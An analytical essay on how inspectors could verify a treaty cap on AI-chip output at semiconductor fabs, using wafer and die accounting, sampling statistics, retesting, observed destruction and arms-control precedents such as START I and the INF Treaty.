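Inspectors can test whether the records agree with one another by adding up a fab's wafers over a fixed period:

opening stock + starts = finished wafers + scrap + closing stock

Stock here means wafers partway through production, which the industry calls work in progress. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines it as the number of lots between the first and last steps. A treaty would have to count wafers instead, because a lot shrinks when wafers break, and engineers can split one lot into several.

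The method resembles nuclear material accounting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nonproliferation treaties require states to declare the amount and location of their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check the accounts through measurements, surveillance and comparisons with each plant's layout. At plants that handle material as powder or liquid, no measurement is exact, so what inspectors find nearly always differs somewhat from what the accounts predict. Inspectors test whether the difference is larger than measurement error could plausibly produce. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 kg, a difference of 1 kg means little, but one of 5 kg needs an explanation.

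Measurement error becomes a serious problem at large plutonium plants. With an error of 1 percent, a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year could be missing 80 kg without raising an alarm, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Wafers are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly. The remaining uncertainty comes from late log entries, unrecorded breakages and test wafers.

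A fab that can count its wafer starts exactly can still declare a false number. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month but declares only 9,500, hiding 5 percent of its starts. Each wafer spends three months in the line, and the fab scraps 5 percent of them. The table shows the first three months of cheating, with two false accounts that the fab could give inspectors. These figures, like the others for this fab, are invented.

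| Over three months | Actual | False account 1: less stock | False account 2: no scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Starts | 30,000 | 28,500 | 28,500 |
| Finished wafers | 28,500 | 28,500 | 28,500 |
| Scrap | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 30,000 | 28,500 | 30,000 |

Both false accounts balance, so inspectors who checked only the paperwork would find nothing wrong. To catch the understated stock, they would have to count the wafers in the line, where they would find 1,500 more than the account lists.

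Inspectors might not need a full count. The 30,000 wafers fill 1,200 carriers, of which 60 hold hidden wafers. If inspectors picked 60 carriers at random and compared the wafer numbers with the fab's declared list, the chance of missing all the hidden wafers would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5 percent. They would have to choose from the carriers in the building, since a sample drawn from the fab's list could not include hidden wafers. The fab would also have to submit the list before it knew inspectors were coming.

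Long production times help with this kind of check. For data centres, Baker suggests requiring operators to keep chips on site for a minimum period, so that they can't avoid inspection by claiming to have just shipped them. A fab needs no such rule, because a wafer stays in the line for months. But a fab could hide 60 carriers in a small storeroom or a van, so inspectors would have to control the exits during the check and know the building well enough to notice a room that isn't on the plans.

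Understating scrap is harder to detect. A fab can replace broken wafers without reporting the replacements, and its records will still account for every wafer in the line and every finished wafer. The cap on starts then becomes a cap on finished wafers. Inspectors would be suspicious of a fab that reported no scrap, but one that reported 1 percent instead of 5 would look well run and could hide about 4 percent of its starts.

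### Counting the blanks

To detect understated scrap, inspectors need a second balance, for blank wafers:

opening blanks + deliveries = starts + test wafers + closing blanks

Suppose the same fab begins the quarter with 6,000 blank wafers and receives 39,000 more. It starts 30,000, uses 9,000 as test wafers and has 6,000 left. If it declares only 28,500 starts, it must account for the other 1,500 blanks. Inspectors who visited the store would discover an overstated stock, and understated deliveries would have to match the supplier's records. The easiest lie would be to report 10,500 test wafers instead of 9,000, an increase of 17 percent.

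Whether inspectors would notice depends on how much honest use of test wafers varies. If it varies from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 900 wafers, an extra 1,500 is only 1.7 standard deviations above normal, too little to justify an accusation. After a year the fab would have hidden 6,000 wafers. If the quarterly variations are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of quarters, so it would be 1,800 for the year and the excess would be 3.3 standard deviations. Inspectors could therefore detect steady cheating by waiting, if they knew the fab's normal use. If the fab had cheated since the first day of the treaty, their baseline would already include the hidden wafers.

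It would be better for inspectors to examine the actual test wafers. They could ask to see a random sample of the blanks that the fab says it used for testing, and identify them by their marks. Polishing a wafer for reuse may remove its mark, so the treaty would have to make the polishing company keep a record or add a new mark. Inspectors would need to examine scrapped production wafers too. If a fab had to keep the pieces until inspectors had seen them, it could not report a wafer as broken and then finish it. It could still conceal a breakage by hiding the pieces, and blank deliveries would remain the best check on that.

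### Monitoring the machines, purchases and exits

Baker considers how a state might under-report chip production on declared machines and lists three ways to detect it. Monitors could install instruments on the machines or their power supplies, track the fab's purchases of materials, and watch its exits continuously for undeclared shipments. He describes these measures to show what is possible with methods similar to those of nuclear arms control, and doesn't recommend them as policy. He wants to detect very large numbers of secret chips, which is easier than confirming a total to within 5 percent.

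Lithography machines are the obvious place for an instrument, since every production wafer has to pass through them. But a count of all exposures would be hard to interpret, because a 7nm-class wafer needs dozens of them and the number varies by product. Counting exposures for one early layer that each product prints once would be simpler. If the example fab reworks 3 percent of its wafers at that layer, it makes 10,300 exposures a month. If it declared only 9,500 starts, it would have to claim a rework rate of more than 8 percent to explain that count. Inspectors could check that claim against the logs of the machines that strip off the light-sensitive coating.

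The counter could be a simple sensor that registers each wafer entering the machine, with a seal to reveal tampering. It wouldn't need to record the pattern or the recipe. The fab's engineers might still object to outside hardware on machines that tolerate almost no dust or vibration. A less intrusive option would be to put a camera and a code reader where the fab loads blank wafers into production carriers. Inspectors could then use the exposure logs to check whether wafers had entered the line some other way.

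Tracking purchases works best for blank wafers, because each production wafer uses exactly one. Purchases of gases, acids and light-sensitive coatings are weaker evidence of wafer starts, because a fab can change how much it uses per wafer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers among the inputs that states could control, but it proposes this to deny wafers to certain fabs, not to count production.

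The closest precedent for watching a factory's exits is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Scher and colleagues note that it allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated sites that had produced such missiles. Inspectors could watch the perimeter and gates permanently, and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. They could not enter the trucks or the factory. American inspectors worked outside a plant in Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the similar but permitted SS-25, so they had to tell the two apart without seeing the production line.

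Wafers would be much harder for gate inspectors to catch than missiles. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the 475 hidden wafers the example fab would finish each month weigh only about 60 kg. They could leave in a van or several cars. INF inspectors could ignore vehicles too small for a missile, but fab inspectors would have to check everyone who came out with a bag. X-rays could reveal a stack of wafers but would be a poor way to tell which chips were on them. If the fab also tested and cut its wafers on site, inspectors would have to look for loose dies.

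Exits are also a poor place to enforce a cap on wafer starts, because inspectors there would count finished wafers and would need to know the scrap rate to work out how many the fab had started. A fab could understate its starts by hiding scrap, even if it declared every finished wafer that left. It makes more sense to put the strictest controls on deliveries and to use exit controls mainly to stop people from removing hidden wafers during an inspection. Inspectors would also need to watch the entrance for undeclared machines, as Baker suggests.

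### How feasible researchers think fab inspections are

Researchers who have studied verification generally consider fab inspections practical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. These measures would include resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and would check a fab's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. They rate tracking raw materials and components as moderately feasible, with one to three years of preparation, but doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI for tracking them to be worthwhile.

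These ratings cover whole categories of inspection. Scher and Thiergart don't estimate how accurately inspectors could count wafers, and "highly feasible" could describe a system that detects a doubling of output but misses a 5 percent excess. Scher and colleagues also think monitoring existing chip production is feasible. Their draft would stop production at plants that inspectors couldn't track, which would give fabs a strong reason to admit inspectors.

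Permanent monitoring on this scale has precedents in the nuclear industry. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, and has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. There are few enough advanced fabs that resident inspectors at all of them would cost little compared with the fabs themselves.

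*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a cruder check. Inspectors could estimate the most chips a fab could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This estimate doesn't depend on the fab's records, but it is useful only if it is close to the cap. If the example fab had a cap of 9,500 wafers a month and enough machines for 12,000, it could hide 2,500 starts a month without exceeding the estimate. Wasil and colleagues expect cheats to conceal manufacturing equipment, which would make the estimate too low.

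Staff may know about cheating that instruments miss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews for checking how states use AI chips, partly because neither needs new technology. How well they work would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The same reasoning applies to fabs. Hiding whole lots would involve planners, software administrators and probably many of the technicians who run the machines. Hiding scrap, which is also harder to detect by counting, might involve only the few people who write the scrap reports and manage the store of blanks, so whistleblowers are less likely to expose it.

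### What fabs could still hide

The balance of blank wafers depends on suppliers, and states can influence their own suppliers. The largest makers of 300 mm wafers are Japanese, so their delivery records would give inspectors evidence from outside China. But China also has companies that make 300 mm wafers, and they could supply a fab without leaving any record abroad. Inspectors would have to monitor those companies too, checking the number of wafers each one polished against the number it sold and stored.

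Memory plants, image-sensor plants and 28nm logic lines buy the same blank 300 mm wafers that advanced lines use, so inspectors can't tell from national sales figures where the wafers went. A company like SMIC could order blanks for one of its older fabs and drive them to an advanced one. The example fab needs only 500 extra blanks a month, or 20 carriers. Inspectors would have to track deliveries to a particular building, and ideally record the ID number of every wafer that entered it.

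Satellite images and electricity data can't replace access to fabs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and intelligence can help a state understand another's activities in broad terms, including its investments in computing and power infrastructure. Satellite images of a fab can show a new building, an extension or extra cooling equipment, but not how many wafers are being processed inside.

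Electricity use follows output only loosely, because a fab has to keep its air clean and its machines ready even when few wafers are running. If 60 percent of its power use were fixed, starting 5 percent more wafers would raise the total by only 2 percent, and hot weather could easily have a larger effect. Meters on individual machines could distinguish processing from idling, but installing them requires the same access as installing a wafer counter, which counts wafers directly.

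None of these checks would reveal a line that inspectors didn't know about. The IAEA's standard nuclear safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under those safeguards. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In Syria and North Korea, the IAEA investigated secret sites after tips from foreign governments. To find secret fabs, Baker suggests satellite surveillance, monitoring of companies that sell materials and machines to fabs, and inspections of suspicious sites at short notice.

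Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. A more realistic danger is that a known fab that officially makes older chips could secretly make advanced ones. The deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC uses for its 7nm-class processes can also print 28nm chips, so a plant outside the cap could contain much of the equipment for advanced production. Inspectors would need the right to visit any plant with such machines and examine partly processed wafers, even if all its declared output was exempt. A state that wanted only 500 extra wafers a month would probably make them secretly at a known plant, because a secret fab would need almost a full set of machines even at that volume.

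## What records and inspectors could confirm about dies that pass

Inspectors can count wafers without knowing what the circuits on them do. Good dies are harder to count because a die is good if it passes an electrical test, and the fab and its customers choose the test and decide what counts as passing.

### How a die gets its pass

At wafer sort, a machine presses the wafer against a probe card, a plate with thousands of fine needles arranged to match the die's contacts. A tester sends power and signals through the card and compares the response with what the designer expects. It can check for short circuits or leaking current, load patterns into the logic and read out the results, or measure how fast the cores can run at a given voltage.

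The test program lists these measurements and sets limits for each. The chip's designer usually writes or approves it, since the designer knows best what the circuit should do. The limits, like the grades, are partly a commercial choice. For example, raising the minimum speed by 5 percent would make some passing dies fail.

The tester gives each die a bin code, a number that indicates its grade or why it failed. Many testers save their results in the Standard Test Data Format, which the equipment maker Teradyne created. A file in this format can hold the wafer's number, the revision of the test program, the coordinates of every die, each measurement with its limits, and the number of dies that passed. A one-letter field marks each bin as a pass or a fail, so an operator could reclassify every die in a bin by changing that letter.

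A packaging house needs much less information. Fabs used to mark each bad die with ink, but now they send an electronic wafer map, a grid of bin codes. After a saw cuts the wafer, a machine reads the map, picks the good dies off the adhesive film underneath and leaves the failures. If the map lists a good die as a failure, the machine leaves it on the film, and anyone who wants it later will need a second, accurate map.

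### What inspectors could measure for themselves

Inspectors can check the size of a die and the number of dies on a wafer by looking, but whether a die passes depends partly on choices the company has made, even when inspectors watch the test.

| Question | How inspectors could answer it | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How big is the die? | measure one | nothing |
| How many fit on a wafer? | count them | nothing |
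| How many passed, on paper? | add up the wafer maps | that the maps match the test results |
| How many really work? | watch the fab rerun the test | that the test and its limits are fair |
| Where did the failures go? | seal them or watch their destruction | that the fab has not swapped them |

US export officials faced a similar problem and also chose the quantities that are easiest to measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid a fab from analysing its customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge even from the file. The bureau preferred to rely on the process node, which the fab knows immediately, and the transistor count, which the fab and the packager can work out together.

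Inspectors who watched the fab retest dies would catch edited records, but not pass limits that were set too high, because the same good dies would fail again. Inspectors could ask the fab to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each test program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. They would then know when the limits might have changed, but engineers revise test programs often while a process is new, so most changes would be innocent. Inspectors could also compare the limits with the finished product's specifications. If a chip is sold with a 1.8 GHz clock, they would have reason to ask why the test rejects every die below 2.2 GHz.

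Inspectors could be sure that a test was fair only if they knew the design and knew that the wafer matched the one declared. Baker and colleagues list this second problem, matching a scanned chip layout to its design code, as an open research challenge in AI verification.

Inspectors could estimate yield without using the processor's design by testing other structures on the same wafer. Fabs already print small test structures in the saw lanes. Suppose a treaty required a 1 mm² structure with a published design beside every die. A fab with 0.26 defects per cm² that made 847,000 dies a month would find a defect in about 2,200 of these structures. Inspectors could then estimate the defect density to within about 4 percent, and the output of working 665 mm² dies to within about 7 percent. In practice the error would be larger, because defects cluster and a simple structure doesn't fail in all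 the ways a processor does. The fab could also deliberately spoil some structures to make its yield look worse.

### Retesting the failures

A fab could pass off good dies as failures by tightening the test limits, changing the bin codes after the test, or marking a whole bin as failing. The dies would be easy to hide. The weaker of the two fabs in the earlier example makes 150,000 good dies a month, each 665 mm². If it falsely failed a tenth of them, the 15,000 dies hidden each month would weigh about 18 kg.

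Random retesting is the most direct check. Suppose that 5 percent of the reported failures are really good, and that inspectors retest n of them using a test they trust. As with the random checks of wafer carriers, the chance of finding at least one good die is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes that the retest passes only half of the good dies, perhaps because its limits are still too strict or because repeated probing has damaged the contacts. The chance is then 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

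| Failures retested | Chance of finding a good die | Chance if the retest misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |
| 90 | 99% | 90% |
| 119 | 99.8% | 95% |

The required sample size hardly depends on how many failed dies the fab has. A sample of 59 dies is enough for a 95 percent chance whether there are 100,000 failed dies or 700,000.

But 5 percent of the failures is a lot of dies when yields are low. At the weaker fab it would be about 37,000 a month, or a quarter of its good dies. If that fab hid only a tenth of its good dies, they would make up 2.1 percent of its reported failures, and inspectors would need to retest 141 dies for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The same number of hidden dies would make up 9.6 percent of reported failures at the cleaner fab, because it has far fewer true failures, and 30 retests would give inspectors the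 same chance.

Finding one good die among the failures doesn't prove that the fab cheated. A dirty needle or a poor contact can make a working die fail, so fabs routinely retest some of their failures. If 1 percent of failures are honest mistakes, a sample of 59 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would therefore have to estimate the rate of false failures. They could retest 200 failures and open an investigation if six or more passed. An honest fab with 1 percent false failures would trigger an investigation 1.6 percent of the time, or about once in five years of monthly checks. A fab with 5 percent false failures would avoid an investigation 6 percent of the time.

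Inspectors should also spread their sample over many wafers, because false failures may be concentrated on some of them. A fab could make 5 percent of its reported failures false by failing every good die on about a quarter of its wafers. If inspectors then took all 59 dies from one wafer, they would have only a 24 percent chance of choosing an affected wafer. Alternatively, they could retest every failure on 11 wafers chosen at random, which gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected wafer.

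Retesting would work best before the saw cuts the wafer, while every die is still in its place and the fab can't swap one for another. For dies that have already left the wafer, inspectors could adapt a method that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose for exported chips in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, in which the owner must send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. They rate this as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. A fab inspector could name a wafer and a set of coordinates and give the fab a day to produce the failed die from that position.

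Fabs would have to supply the probe card, since each design needs its own, and probably the test machine. Inspectors could keep a machine sealed between visits, but they would still depend on the company's engineers to run it. Inspectors could also interview those engineers, since a scheme to tighten test limits would involve people at both the fab and the designer.

### Destroying the failures

Inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a rejected die was good if they could be sure nobody would ever use it. If a treaty extended the MIRI draft's rule on broken chips to dies, a fab that reported a good die as bad would either have it counted anyway or lose it.

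Observed destruction has precedents. Baker reports that the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. For AI chips, he describes inspectors watching the destruction, and surveillance equipment for when no inspector is present. He also mentions the cheaper alternative of storing chips until they are obsolete and then eliminating them.

Storage suits a good-area cap less well. If the weaker fab falsely failed 15,000 dies a month and inspectors sealed all its rejects for three years, 540,000 good dies would build up in storage. A state that left the treaty could break the seals and use those dies. Other states would know immediately, but the seals would not delay their use.

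Packaging is a convenient time for the check. After the machine picks out the good dies, the rejects remain on the film in their original positions, so the gaps show how many dies the packager has taken. For a 665 mm² die at the weaker fab, an average film would have 14 gaps and 66 rejects. If the map listed 14 passes and the film had 17 gaps, three dies would be unaccounted for. Counting the gaps by camera would require no knowledge of the circuit, and the packager could then crush the rejects while the camera was still recording.

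A fab might respond by filling the gaps with worthless silicon. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar trick from the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and fooled inspectors who checked labels by showing them non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Replica dies might likewise fool a camera that only counted them. Inspectors would have to examine some of the rejects under a microscope and compare their circuits with those of a die they had seen on an uncut wafer.

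Destroying every failed die would also have drawbacks for the fab. Engineers cut open failed dies to find out what went wrong, so a treaty would need to let them keep a small number, perhaps counted as good. The fab would also lose rejects that it might later have sold in a lower grade. Many wafers in a die bank are still uncut, with failed dies beside good ones. A laser could disable each failed die in place, but the debris might damage neighbouring dies, so fabs would probably prefer to keep those wafers under seal.

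Under a good-area cap, inspectors would need to check rejected dies regularly from the start, since most of the dies from a low-yield fab are rejects. Leaving waste out of a verification system can create a gap. Standard nuclear safeguards originally did not cover certain nuclear wastes. States that accept the later Additional Protocol let IAEA inspectors check that nobody is diverting material from those wastes, but these checks are not routine.

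### Packaging receipts

Inspectors can also check the fab's count of good dies against the packaging house's records. Over any period, the fab's opening die bank plus its declared good dies should equal the dies it sent for packaging plus its closing die bank. The packager's receipts should match the fab's shipments, and the packager's output should equal its receipts minus losses.

Suppose the weaker fab makes 150,000 good dies in a month but declares 135,000, and packages all 150,000 in pairs. If a fifth of the packages fail, 60,000 finished chips will work. The declared dies would make only 67,500 packages, so the packager would have to claim that 89 percent of its packages worked, when only 80 percent did. That might look like normal progress, especially if the packager had just bought better machines. Inspectors could check the claim by counting the broken packages.

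The packager's receipts don't help inspectors detect hidden dies that the fab keeps. A state preparing to leave the treaty would store those dies with an accurate map and package them after it left, so the packager's accounts would balance until then. To address this breakout risk, inspectors have to retest or destroy the rejects.

The comparison is also stronger when the packager is independent of the fab. Some fabs do their own packaging, while others use outside firms, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes as providers of third-party manufacturing and testing. Receipts from an outside firm with foreign customers and a reputation to lose would be better evidence than receipts from a packager that the fab owned.

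### Why fabs guard their yields

Fabs have reason to keep their yields secret, because yield largely determines what each good die costs. If a processed wafer costs $10,000 to make, each good die costs about $714 when there are 14 on the wafer and about $244 when there are 41. A customer who knew the yield would know how far the fab could cut its price, and a rival would learn how well the process worked. SMIC has a further reason for secrecy, because US officials could use its yields to judge how well their export controls were working.

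Even friendly governments have trouble obtaining yield figures. In March 2023 the US Department of Commerce asked companies applying for CHIPS Act subsidies to submit detailed financial models, including expected yields. South Korean companies and officials objected that this could expose trade secrets. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all eventually accepted awards, but outsiders can't tell how much yield data they handed over. Treaty inspectors would ask for more than the Commerce Department, which wanted forecasts and was offering billions of dollars. They would want actual results every month, and some of them would come from a rival state.

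As a compromise, a fab could declare its total good die area for the month without breaking it down by product or wafer. But inspectors who also knew the number of wafer starts could use the two figures to calculate the average yield. If the fab made only one product, that average would be the exact figure it wanted to protect.

Reporting one total for several products keeps the yield more confidential but also makes cheating harder to detect. In the earlier estimate for SMIC's line, AI dies account for 75 m² of about 1,750 m² a month, so hiding a tenth of them would change the total by 0.4 percent.

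Cryptography could keep more of the detail secret. After each wafer sort, the fab would send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the wafer map, which would hide the map's contents but expose any later change to them. At the end of the month, the fab would declare a total and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the secret maps add up to that total. Inspectors would then choose some wafers at random, and the fab would reveal the maps of those wafers for inspectors to compare with the silicon.

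Like tamper-proof wafer logs, this would prevent later edits but not false entries. The random checks would also reveal much of the secret, since fifty maps from the weaker fab would show its yield to within roughly a percentage point. The fab would therefore have to trust the inspectors' promise of confidentiality.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest using an AI system that both sides trust. They discuss it mainly for evaluating AI models and say it depends on favourable technical developments. In a fab, such a system could read the design and the test program and report only whether the limits were reasonable. The arms-control record on protecting secrets is moderately encouraging. Baker notes that inspectors verify nuclear agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, but he thinks it is unclear whether the same will be possible for AI.

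### What fabs and packagers already attest under US law

Since January 2025, the US foundry due diligence rule has required some fabs and packagers to attest to what their chips contain. Under the rule, any logic chip made with a 16/14nm-class or denser process is presumed to be a controlled AI chip, which needs an export licence. This presumption doesn't hold if the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer. Otherwise, either a fab that packages the chip itself or an approved packager can overcome the presumption by attesting that the chip's transistor count is below a threshold.

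The thresholds are low for an AI chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts them at about 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on whether the chip contains HBM and on the year of export. Under earlier guidance, fabs were to be suspicious only of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips below that figure could still exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order dies just under it and have another company combine them in one package. The new rule therefore counts all the transistors in the final package. Splitting a chip into smaller dies wouldn't evade a good-area cap, because two small dies count for as much as one die of their combined area.

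The rule is still in force, but the government has changed it twice this year. For now, designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries count as authorised if they agree to supply information that the fab then reports. From 31 December they must apply for approval, and will stay authorised for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this change from 13 April.

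The second change took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it narrows the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that fabs and the 24 approved packagers can no longer use their own attestations for designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies to designers whose parent companies are based there. The aim is to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from dividing a design into chips that each stay below the threshold.

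The rule shows that fabs and packagers can exchange the facts about a chip's design that inspectors would want under a good-area cap. Those facts don't help inspectors tell whether a die passed, because a working die and a dead one have the same transistor count. Fabs must also send the government quarterly reports on authorised designers, listing the products and the quantities sold. Under a treaty, the reports would also have to include the quantities made, rejected and stored.

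Enforcement is another weakness. CSIS doubts that the bureau has the capacity to monitor everyone the rule covers, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The rule also depends on firms that have reasons to obey US law. The bureau won't approve designers or packagers with headquarters in China because they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". A cap on SMIC's good die area would depend largely on records from Chinese firms, and the Chinese government, whose compliance the inspectors would be checking, could pressure those firms to misreport.

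## Counting rules that combine wafers and dies

Inspectors can count wafers more easily than good dies, but good die area is a better measure of how much AI hardware a state is gaining. A treaty could use the wafer count to limit the errors in the die count. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one of four ways to do this, which is to count finished chips and check the total against wafer records. The other three adapt ideas from nuclear arms control and from the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and no published proposal appears to contain them.

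### An agreed yield for every wafer

Negotiators could agree on a fixed yield in advance and use it to convert each wafer start into good die area, whatever the wafer actually produces. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, counted warheads in this way. Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The Trident D-5, a submarine-launched missile, counted as eight warheads even though most or all D-5s carried fewer by 2010 (Pifer, *New START*, 2010).

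A wafer holds 80 of the 665 mm² dies from the earlier example, with a combined area of 532 cm². If the agreed yield is 40 percent, each wafer counts as 213 cm² of good die area, so a state with a limit of 100 m² a month may start about 4,700 wafers a month.

| True yield | Counted area | Actual good die area | Good dies a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 m² | 50 m² | 75,000 |
| 40% | 100 m² | 100 m² | 150,000 |
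| 60% | 100 m² | 150 m² | 226,000 |

If the agreed yield were 40 percent at every fab and never changed, this rule would be a wafer cap expressed in square metres. It differs from a wafer cap only if the agreed yield varies between fabs or products, or changes over time.

Checking the numbers in START I required fairly little access. According to the U.S. Department of State's text of the *START Treaty*, inspectors who examined a missile confirmed only that it carried no more warheads than its assigned number. Fab inspectors could likewise check a few times a year that the true yield was no higher than 40 percent. Ten random wafers hold 800 dies, enough to measure yield to within three or four percentage points if dies fail independently. Clustered defects would make the estimate less precise.

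Overcounting a state's weapons protects the other side but puts that state at a disadvantage. Pifer reports that in July 2009 START I counted more than 5,900 warheads for the United States, which had deployed only about 2,200. New START, the 2010 successor, instead counted the warheads actually on each missile and relied more heavily on inspections to do so.

How often negotiators would need to revise the agreed yield depends on how much error they accept. If they accept 10 percent, they have to raise the agreed yield whenever the true yield rises by a tenth. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield had doubled in about a year, and at that rate they would need a revision every seven weeks. With a 25 percent tolerance, they would need one every four months. On a mature line, where the defect density might fall from 0.10 to 0.09 per cm² in a year, the agreed yield would stay within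 even the 10 percent tolerance for about 17 months.

Wafers are also counted some time before they are tested. If a wafer spends three months in the line and yields are doubling every year, the yield rises by 19 percent before the wafer reaches the tester. The agreed yield would therefore have to be a forecast.

Missiles were easier in this respect, because a missile has a fixed number of places for warheads. START I let each side lower the number of warheads counted for some missile types, but in certain cases that side first had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. A fab has no equivalent part that its owner could destroy to keep the yield low.

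Revising the agreed yield to match measured yields would also give the fab a reason to perform badly while inspectors were measuring. Soviet factory managers had a similar reason to hold back output, since beating one year's target usually meant a higher target the next. Negotiators could avoid this with a fixed schedule that raised the agreed yield from 20 to 50 percent over five years, regardless of what the fab achieved. The fab would then not have to reveal its yield, but the count would be wrong whenever the actual yield differed from the schedule.

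A counting rule needs a separate assumed yield for each new die. Under START I, a new missile type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it, and some new types also had a minimum based on the weight the missile could carry. A chip treaty could similarly calculate a minimum yield for a new die from the fab's yield on its previous die. Under the Poisson model, a 40 percent yield at 665 mm² implies 0.14 defects per cm², and so a 58 percent yield at 400 mm². Without such a rule, a fab that switched to the smaller die would get about 330 cm² of good die area from each wafer but still be counted as producing only 213 cm².

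States can also exploit a rule that undercounts an item by shifting production towards that item. New START counted each bomber as one weapon, although bombers could carry between 6 and 20. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) noted that a state could use the room this left under the limit to put more warheads on its fast ballistic missiles.

### Counting every die until the fab destroys it

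A more cautious treaty could assume a yield of 100 percent and let the fab earn deductions. Every die on a finished wafer would count, working or not, until inspectors had seen it destroyed:

counted area = finished wafers × dies per wafer × area per die − area destroyed under observation

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, defines production in much the same way. The current text, published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), defines it as the amount produced "minus the amount destroyed by technologies to be approved by the Parties", and also subtracts chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. An earlier wording, also from UNEP, subtracts the destroyed chemicals but not those used to make others.

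The closest equivalent in AI proposals is Scher and colleagues' rule that owners' broken chips count as functional. It requires a certificate each time chips are destroyed and forbids salvaging parts without permission.

This moves the burden of proof to the producer. Under an ordinary good-area cap, inspectors who suspect that a fab's rejects include working dies have to find one, whereas here the fab has to show that the rejects no longer exist. The weaker fab in the two-state example makes 150,000 good dies a month and 697,000 failures, and if it can't account for 5 percent of them, its count rises from 100 to 123 m². For the cleaner fab, with 142,000 failures, the count would rise only to 105 m².

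A state could refuse to admit observers, but its fab would then get no deductions and could start only about 1,880 wafers a month. That would give the weaker fab 27,000 good dies and the cleaner one 77,000, so both would have a strong reason to let observers in. The limit would still work without yield information, as long as inspectors could count wafers.

The rule also avoids the argument over what "good" means, because a partly faulty die counts in full if the fab keeps it and not at all if the fab destroys it. With the hypothetical 25-core design, the weaker fab could keep 40 of the 80 dies on each wafer, including those with up to five dead cores, and each wafer would use 266 cm² of the fab's allowance. Near its limit, the fab might destroy the dies with dead cores and keep only perfect ones, as fishermen under a catch quota throw back small fish to leave room for bigger ones. The counted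 area would stay the same, but it would contain more computing power.

Observing the destruction would take a lot of work. The weaker fab's failures weigh about 840 kg a month, which is easy to crush, but inspectors have to be sure that the fab isn't crushing worthless silicon in place of good dies. The fab would not have to show inspectors its test programs, but they would learn its average yield from the share of dies it destroyed.

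The timing of destruction could cause accidental violations. Under an annual limit of 1,200 m², the weaker fab would finish the year 39 percent over if it had not yet destroyed its December rejects. A treaty would need a grace period, or the fab would need to destroy rejects continuously.

Negotiators would also have to tie each deduction to a die that had already been counted. The Montreal definition doesn't say that the destroyed chemicals must come from the same year's production. If a chip treaty copied that wording, a fab could crush rejects left over from before the treaty and keep an equal area of new dies. Counting from wafer starts instead of finished wafers would help inspectors account for scrap, because a fab that broke a wafer would want to show them the pieces.

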